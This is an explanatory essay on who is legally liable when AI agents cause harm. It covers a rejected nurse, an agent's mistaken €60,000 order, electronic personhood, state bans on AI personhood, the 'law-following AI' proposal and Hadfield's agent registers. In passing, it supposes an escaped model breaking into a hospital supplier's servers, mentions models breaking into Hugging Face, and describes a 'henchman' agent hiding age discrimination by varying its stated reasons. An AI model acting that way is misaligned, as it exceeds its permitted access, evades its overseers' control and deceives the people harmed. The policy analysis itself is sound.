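In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia reached a different result, ruling for OpenAI in a case about a false answer from ChatGPT. According to Chang, a journalist had asked the chatbot a question and recognised within about 90 minutes that the answer was wrong. The cases differ in their facts as well as their law, because the journalist had not relied on the answer, while Google shows its summaries to the general public.

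The reasoning in the German ruling could matter if B's agent told other employers that a candidate had invented a degree. The company that sent the message could not easily defend itself by telling those employers to check the claim. The ruling is less relevant if the agent only gives C a low score, because the harm then comes from losing the job and not from a published statement.

### The American debate in autumn 2026

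The White House would rather rely on such lawsuits than on new safety rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as telling Congress in September that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. On 9 October the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm.

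This policy fits poorly with the same administration's actions on hiring. Many AI hiring claims concern *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and according to Maatman and colleagues, the federal employment commission then told its staff to close its investigations of them. Applicants can still sue, but they must gather evidence without the commission's help.

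The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also spoke about agents in September. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) summarises the remarks as "liability follows the instruction". This principle works well if C tells its agent to reject everyone over 50. It gives a less clear answer in the Australian case, where the user asked for a place in a class but apparently not for a break-in.

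In Congress, Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking would make a developer's liability depend on its precautions, while Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If A had tested its model thoroughly and the model still broke into a hospital supplier's servers, A would have a good defence under the Hawley–Murphy bill but not under Trahan's draft.

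### When the agent rejects the wrong applicant

Suppose D's service returns the wrong record and B's agent rejects a qualified nurse for a job paying €45,000 a year. In the EU, the nurse cannot use the new product liability rules, because her loss is purely financial. A claim against C or D under data protection law is more promising, though she would have to prove that she would have got the job without the error. If other applicants were equally qualified, she may have lost only a chance of getting it.

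In the United States, the nurse's best claim may be against D. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, companies that compile reports on people for employers must follow reasonable procedures to make those reports accurate. If D's degree checks count as such reports, the nurse could sue D even though D took no part in the hiring decision. Chang notes that applicants suing Eightfold AI, which recommends candidates to recruiters, have also relied on this law rather than arguing that the company is the employers' agent.

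The answer changes if D's record was correct and the agent ranked the nurse low because of her age. In the United States, C would then be the obvious defendant, and the Workday decisions would also allow a claim against B. D did nothing wrong, and A would be difficult to sue even if its model was the source of the bias, because A was neither the employer nor clearly the employer's agent. The nurse would not need to sue A if B or C paid, but B might then try to recover the money from A under their contract. Workday already agrees with its customers on who will cover such claims, so the company that loses in court may not bear the final cost.

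### When the agent spends too much

Suppose instead that C lets the agent order degree checks from D at €12 each. C needs 50 checks, which would cost €600. The agent misreads a list and orders 5,000, for €60,000.

C probably owes D the money, because C gave the agent access to its account and D had no reason to ask whether a person had approved each order. Most American states have a statute under which software can form a contract for the company using it, even if no employee reviews the deal. C has a stronger case if D knew, or should have realised, that the order was a mistake, for instance because C had never ordered more than 60 checks at once.

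C would then try to recover the money from B. The EU's product liability rules do not help, because C is a company and its loss is financial. American negligence and product liability claims would probably also fail because the loss is financial. C therefore depends on its contract with B, which may limit B's liability to, say, one month's subscription. C has no contract with A, so it is unlikely to recover anything from A, even if A's model caused the mistake.

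A €1,000 spending limit would have prevented nearly all of this loss. C could have set one, and B could have made it the default. The purchase is easier to deal with than the rejection because two businesses can agree in advance who will pay for an error, whereas the nurse had no chance to negotiate.

### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

*Strict liability* means that a company pays for harm without anyone having to prove that it was careless. The best argument for it is that agents can cause harm even when every company in the chain has behaved reasonably. Under negligence law, this many-hands problem leaves the victim to bear the loss. Developers can spread that cost across their customers or insure against it. Strict liability would also give them a reason to look for precautions that no court has yet required.

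Opponents worry that developers would pay for harms they could not prevent, and so withhold useful products. Calo expects American courts to reject strict liability for AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. He adds that negligence law has pushed companies towards better testing in computer security. Splitting the cost is also difficult. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an openly available model and runs it on a cloud company's servers, and the agent harms another firm. The model's developer may not even know that the agent exists.

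Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying their models may deserve a share. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the remaining gaps in liability as especially serious for model developers. Both points favour giving A some liability, but neither shows that A should pay for everything others do with its model.

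The case for strict liability is stronger against B when its finished product injures someone. B chose the model, the tools and the limits on what the agent may do, and it can set its prices to cover the risk. The EU has largely adopted this approach for physical injury and damage to private property. Making A pay whenever any agent built on its model causes harm would go much further, because A would be liable for the choices of thousands of businesses it cannot supervise.

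Strict liability would also do little for the nurse if legislators kept the usual exclusion for financial losses. Removing that exclusion completely could expose B to a claim from every unsuccessful applicant. A narrower rule could make B and C pay a fixed sum whenever they reject someone because of a factual error that a reasonable check would have caught. Reasonable care would then matter again, but the nurse would no longer have to prove that she would have got the job.

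## Could an AI system bear duties itself, or be registered to someone who does?

A nurse rejected by a hiring agent can sue the companies behind it but not the agent itself, because no law treats software as able to owe her a legal duty. Some lawyers and legislators have considered changing this by giving AI systems legal duties. A more modest idea is to leave the duties with people and companies but register each agent, so that anyone it harms can find out who is responsible.

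### Electronic persons

In a non-binding resolution in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider new liability rules for robots. One option was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Other options were compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a public register in which a number would link each robot to its fund.

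If B's heating agent, which caused €30,000 of damage to a home, were an electronic person, it would owe the money itself. But it owns nothing, so somebody would first have to set up a fund for it. If B paid in €10,000 and the law limited B's liability to that amount, the homeowner would lose the remaining €20,000, which B would otherwise owe under the EU's new product liability rules.

More than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to the idea in an open letter in April 2018. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that companies were a poor model for robot personality because a company always has people who represent and direct it. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. UNESCO's member states took the same position a year later.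 The objection about robots' abilities has weakened as agents have improved, but the one about companies does not depend on how capable an agent is.

### American states that have ruled it out

US law does not recognise AI systems as persons, and some states have passed laws to keep it that way. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and describes four enacted laws as bans, but their wording differs more than that label suggests. North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill and passed only a general definition of "person" (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Tennessee's law also relies on a definition, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

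| State | Date | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since 1 July 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | Defines "person" without forbidding anyone to grant personhood |
| Utah | In force since 1 May 2024 | Forbids courts, the legislature and other rule-making bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI |
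| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | Excludes AI, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state's code |

Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill seems to have gone no further, since in June HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) named a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also declare that AI systems are not sentient. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would also declare that they are not conscious and deny them the status of a spouse.

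The reasons for these laws vary. Idaho's sponsor was worried about trees that own themselves and orangutans with rights, and AI was a minor part of the bill. Tennessee's sponsors pointed to AI chief executives and chatbots on election ballots. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports another concern, that companies could avoid responsibility by blaming an AI system that had become a legal person. California's AB 316 addresses that danger more directly by stopping defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. The Idaho and Utah laws don't specify who is liable in the AI's place.

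AI Frontiers argues that the bans are premature, because an agent that could own property might be able to pay for harm it caused. It also warns that an agent might use property rights to accumulate wealth and power, and that companies might find it easier to evade liability. It says today's language models probably should not be legal persons. Legislatures can repeal the bans, although The Regulatory Review objects that they close the question permanently. While the bans are in force, they mainly stop judges from recognising an AI system as a person on their own initiative.

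### Duties without rights

The best-developed proposal for putting duties on AI systems comes from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which wants the law to treat advanced agents as "legal actors". A legal actor has legal duties and can take actions that the law attributes to it, but it lacks the rights of a legal person. An agent with this status could therefore break the law, but it could not own property or sue anyone.

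Rights and duties do not always go together. Young children, for example, have rights but few duties, because they cannot yet reason well about the rights of others. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that advanced agents would be in the reverse position. They could read a statute, work out whether an action would breach it and change their plans. If a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, a law requiring it to do so would seem reasonable, even though nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing.

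The duties would come from existing law, above all core criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on civil wrongs such as negligence. Developers would have to design their agents to obey these laws even when a user told them not to. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law when doing so is useful and they are likely to get away with it.

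Suppose C tells the hiring agent to reject everyone over 50. A henchman might comply and vary its stated reasons to hide the pattern, whereas a law-following agent would refuse. The law-following design would help much less if D returned an incorrect degree record, because the agent would have no sign of the error. It also might not prevent the agent from disadvantaging older applicants through a bias that neither B nor the agent had detected.

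O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to make people responsible as well. Developers might have to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, and companies that deploy an agent might be strictly liable if it breaks the law. They are most definite about government, where an agent would have to pass a test before officials could use it in high-stakes work. They are unsure when private businesses should face the same requirement, so C might never have to test its agent in this way.

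Many laws also require a particular state of mind, such as an intention to break into a computer. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to pursue some end, which people can look for in an agent's behaviour whether or not it has feelings. On this view, if A's escaped model had spent four days working its way into the hospital supplier's servers, a court could find that the model intended to get in, although that would not show that A's engineers intended it. Another option is to write a separate criminal code for AI agents that does not require a particular state of mind.

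It is unclear whether a state that bans AI personhood could adopt this scheme. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) chapter defines personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of a person. A legal actor would have only obligations, so Utah's ban may not cover one. But Liebman says the dominant academic theory treats anything with legal rights *or* duties as a legal person, in which case the ban would apply. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a possible precedent in Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality. An unsettled estate, for example, can owe tax. The precedent is imperfect because an estate has assets to pay with and heirs to deal with the tax office.

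### Punishment, payment and blame

A court could not usefully fine an agent that has no right to own money, but it could have the agent modified, restricted or switched off. O'Keefe and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that authorities might temporarily ban an agent from paid work or cancel its registration. These measures would protect the public from that agent, but regulators can already get much the same result by ordering a recall.

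It is unclear whether such penalties would deter an agent. AI Frontiers suggests that an agent with goals of its own would need computing power and other resources, so the threat of losing them might influence it, but it accepts that this needs much more research. The law-following proposal relies less on deterrence, since developers would build obedience into the agent from the start. It depends on whether they can do this reliably and whether a test can detect failure.

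The agent's victims would still have to get compensation from B, C or another company. Duties on the agent could help them by giving courts a standard for judging its conduct. An employer is normally liable for an employee's act only if the employee has committed a civil wrong. To apply the same rule to a company using AI, a court needs a way to decide whether the agent acted wrongfully.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that legislators could extend negligence liability to purely financial losses when an agent has acted unlawfully. This might help the nurse if the agent ranked her low because of her age. If the agent only relied on D's wrong record, it might not have broken any law, and she would be no better off.

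Critics worry that talk of an AI agent's duties lets its makers escape responsibility. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users would have their own duty to ensure that the agent obeys the law. In their view, the greater danger is that a company replaces an employee, who must follow the law, with software that has no legal duties.

This answer works for companies that build or use henchmen, but it is incomplete. O'Keefe and colleagues expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally, and leave open who should be liable when they do. If B's agent had passed an official test, B would argue that it had done everything the law required. Legislators would need to specify that passing the test is no defence to a claim for compensation.

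### How far the comparison with companies goes

Companies are the main precedent for O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that the law should require AI agents to be law-abiding by design. Companies are artificial too, and the law does more than punish them after they misbehave. American states grant company charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors violate their own duties if they intentionally make the company act illegally, and they must also watch for violations by others in the company.

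That is a good argument for checking agents before they start work, but a weaker one for making an agent the duty-bearer, because most of these controls work through people. A director can lose a job, a reputation or savings, and a fine on the company costs its shareholders money. An agent can act without a person carrying out each step, and under this proposal it owns nothing.

Company law may offer a way to assign duties without changing the legal status of AI. AI Frontiers notes that the state bans do not settle whether a corporation can be run by agents that are not persons. If people set up such a company, it would bear the duties. It could hold money and insurance, and the nurse could sue it like any other business. As with any other business, though, it might be unable to pay her if its founders had put in only $1,000.

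### Registering models and agents

Police can use a car's number plate to trace its owner, who has legal duties that the car does not. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes registers for advanced AI models and for agents, based partly on existing registers for cars, professionals and companies.

The model register is meant to inform governments. Hadfield first suggested it in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A would have to disclose:

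- the model's training compute, the amount of training data and the number of parameters;
- the nature and sources of that data;
- the tests A has run on the model's behaviour and safety;
- what A knows about its capabilities and risks.

These disclosures would be confidential. A developer would not have to meet any safety standard to register, but it could face penalties for an incomplete or fraudulent entry. The proposed threshold was just above GPT-4, the largest model available at the time, and Hadfield and her co-authors expected it to change. They chose it because governments knew so little about models beyond that point, and they did not assume that danger began there.

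Business customers would do much of the enforcement. Before buying access to A's model, B would have to check that it was registered, much as employers check that a new recruit has the right to work. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and B would have to stop using the model. Suspension would put pressure even on a foreign developer that ignored the regulator, because it would lose its customers in the country.

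The agent register is instead meant to show whom to sue. A company's registration includes an address for legal papers, but an agent that has been trading online for several days has none, and the businesses it deals with may not know who set it to work. Hadfield would therefore link each agent publicly to an accountable person or company. Legislators would first have to decide whether the user or the developer of the underlying model should be accountable, because a register can only record their choice.

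Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let agents own property and be sued directly, in which case they would also need assets or insurance.

### How many agents are there?

AI systems are harder to count than cars because one model can run as thousands of copies at once. Gardhouse and colleagues cite *How to Count AIs*, a forthcoming article by Yonathan Arbel and co-authors. Its subtitle links liability to "individuation", the problem of deciding what counts as one AI.

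Suppose B has 800 customers with 50 vacancies each, and its software starts a separate copy of the agent for every vacancy. A regulator that wants to register or suspend "the agent" could mean any of the following.

| What counts as one agent | How many there are | What a suspension would stop |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 1 | B's product and everything else that businesses have built on the model |
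| B's product | 1 | Recruitment with the agent at all 800 employers |
| An employer's installation | 800 | That employer's copies only |
| A running copy | 40,000 | Work on one vacancy, until the employer starts an identical copy |

Each employer's installation is probably the best unit to register for finding a responsible company, because one business chose its settings and permissions. It is the wrong unit for a fault in A's model, which would affect all 800 employers, so each entry also needs to link the installation to B's product and A's model. Registering each running copy separately would add little, but each copy needs its own number in C's logs so that an investigator can tell which one rejected the nurse.

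How AI systems are counted would matter even more if they became legal persons. B could create 40,000 new persons in a morning, each perhaps with its own small fund and limited liability. AI Frontiers raises a similar worry about voting, since one company could create a large number of digital voters. Punishment would also be difficult, because switching off the copy that broke the law would leave 39,999 others that might do the same in the same situation.

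### An entry for the hiring agent

An entry in Hadfield's agent register must at least let others reliably identify an accountable person. An entry for C's installation of the hiring agent would probably need more than that to be useful.

| Part of the entry | Example | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification number | A number that the agent includes in its emails and orders | Anyone who deals with the agent |
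| Responsible company | C, with an address for legal papers | The nurse, or a supplier with an unpaid bill |
| Product and version | B's hiring agent, version 4.2 | An investigator looking for a shared fault |
| Model | The registration number of A's model | A regulator suspending the model |
| Authority | May order degree checks, up to €1,000 a month | D and other suppliers |
| Insurance | The insurer and the maximum payment | Anyone with a claim |
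| Status | Active, suspended or closed | Suppliers and cloud companies |

B will already have to enter its agent in the EU's database of high-risk systems, but that entry describes the product B sells and does not list what each private employer has allowed its copy to do.

The register could have prevented the mistaken order for 5,000 degree checks. It would have shown that C's agent was allowed to spend only €1,000 a month, so D's software would have refused an order for €60,000. If D had accepted the order anyway, C would have had a much better argument that it did not owe the money.

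The register would also help when an agent keeps running after its owner has closed down, because the cloud company hosting it could see that the responsible company no longer existed and stop the agent. If B's agent delegated interviews to another firm's agent, B could identify that firm before sending it any candidates, but the register would not show whether the two agents' scoring systems were compatible.

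### False entries, private agents and cost

Even an accurate entry might not help the nurse, because C could name a subsidiary with no assets as the responsible company. She would then know whom to sue but recover nothing. Compulsory insurance would help her more than a penalty for fraud. A dishonest user could also give an agent somebody else's number, so the register would need a technical way to confirm that a message came from the agent named in it, as banks do with card payments.

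Registration also works only where somebody checks it and can refuse to deal with the agent. D can refuse an order from an unregistered agent, but a candidate who receives a rejection email has no transaction to refuse. If C ran an unregistered agent on its own computers just to rank CVs, no supplier would encounter it. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of a model it downloads for internal use. A person running an agent privately at home would be even harder to find. A register also would not have stopped the models that broke into Hugging Face, because the victim of a break-in has no chance to ask for a registration number.

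Hadfield thinks the disclosures for models should not be a major burden, but checking registrations could be harder. She suggests that software might check a model's status with every request it sends the model. If each of B's 40,000 copies sent 100 requests a day, there would be four million checks a day for one product. Computers can handle this volume, but if the register went offline, either 800 employers would have to stop using the agent or the copies would continue unchecked. Checking once a day would take less computing and be more robust, though a suspended model could keep running for up to 24 hours. That delay might be acceptable for recruitment, but much less so for an agent that can empty a bank account in a minute.
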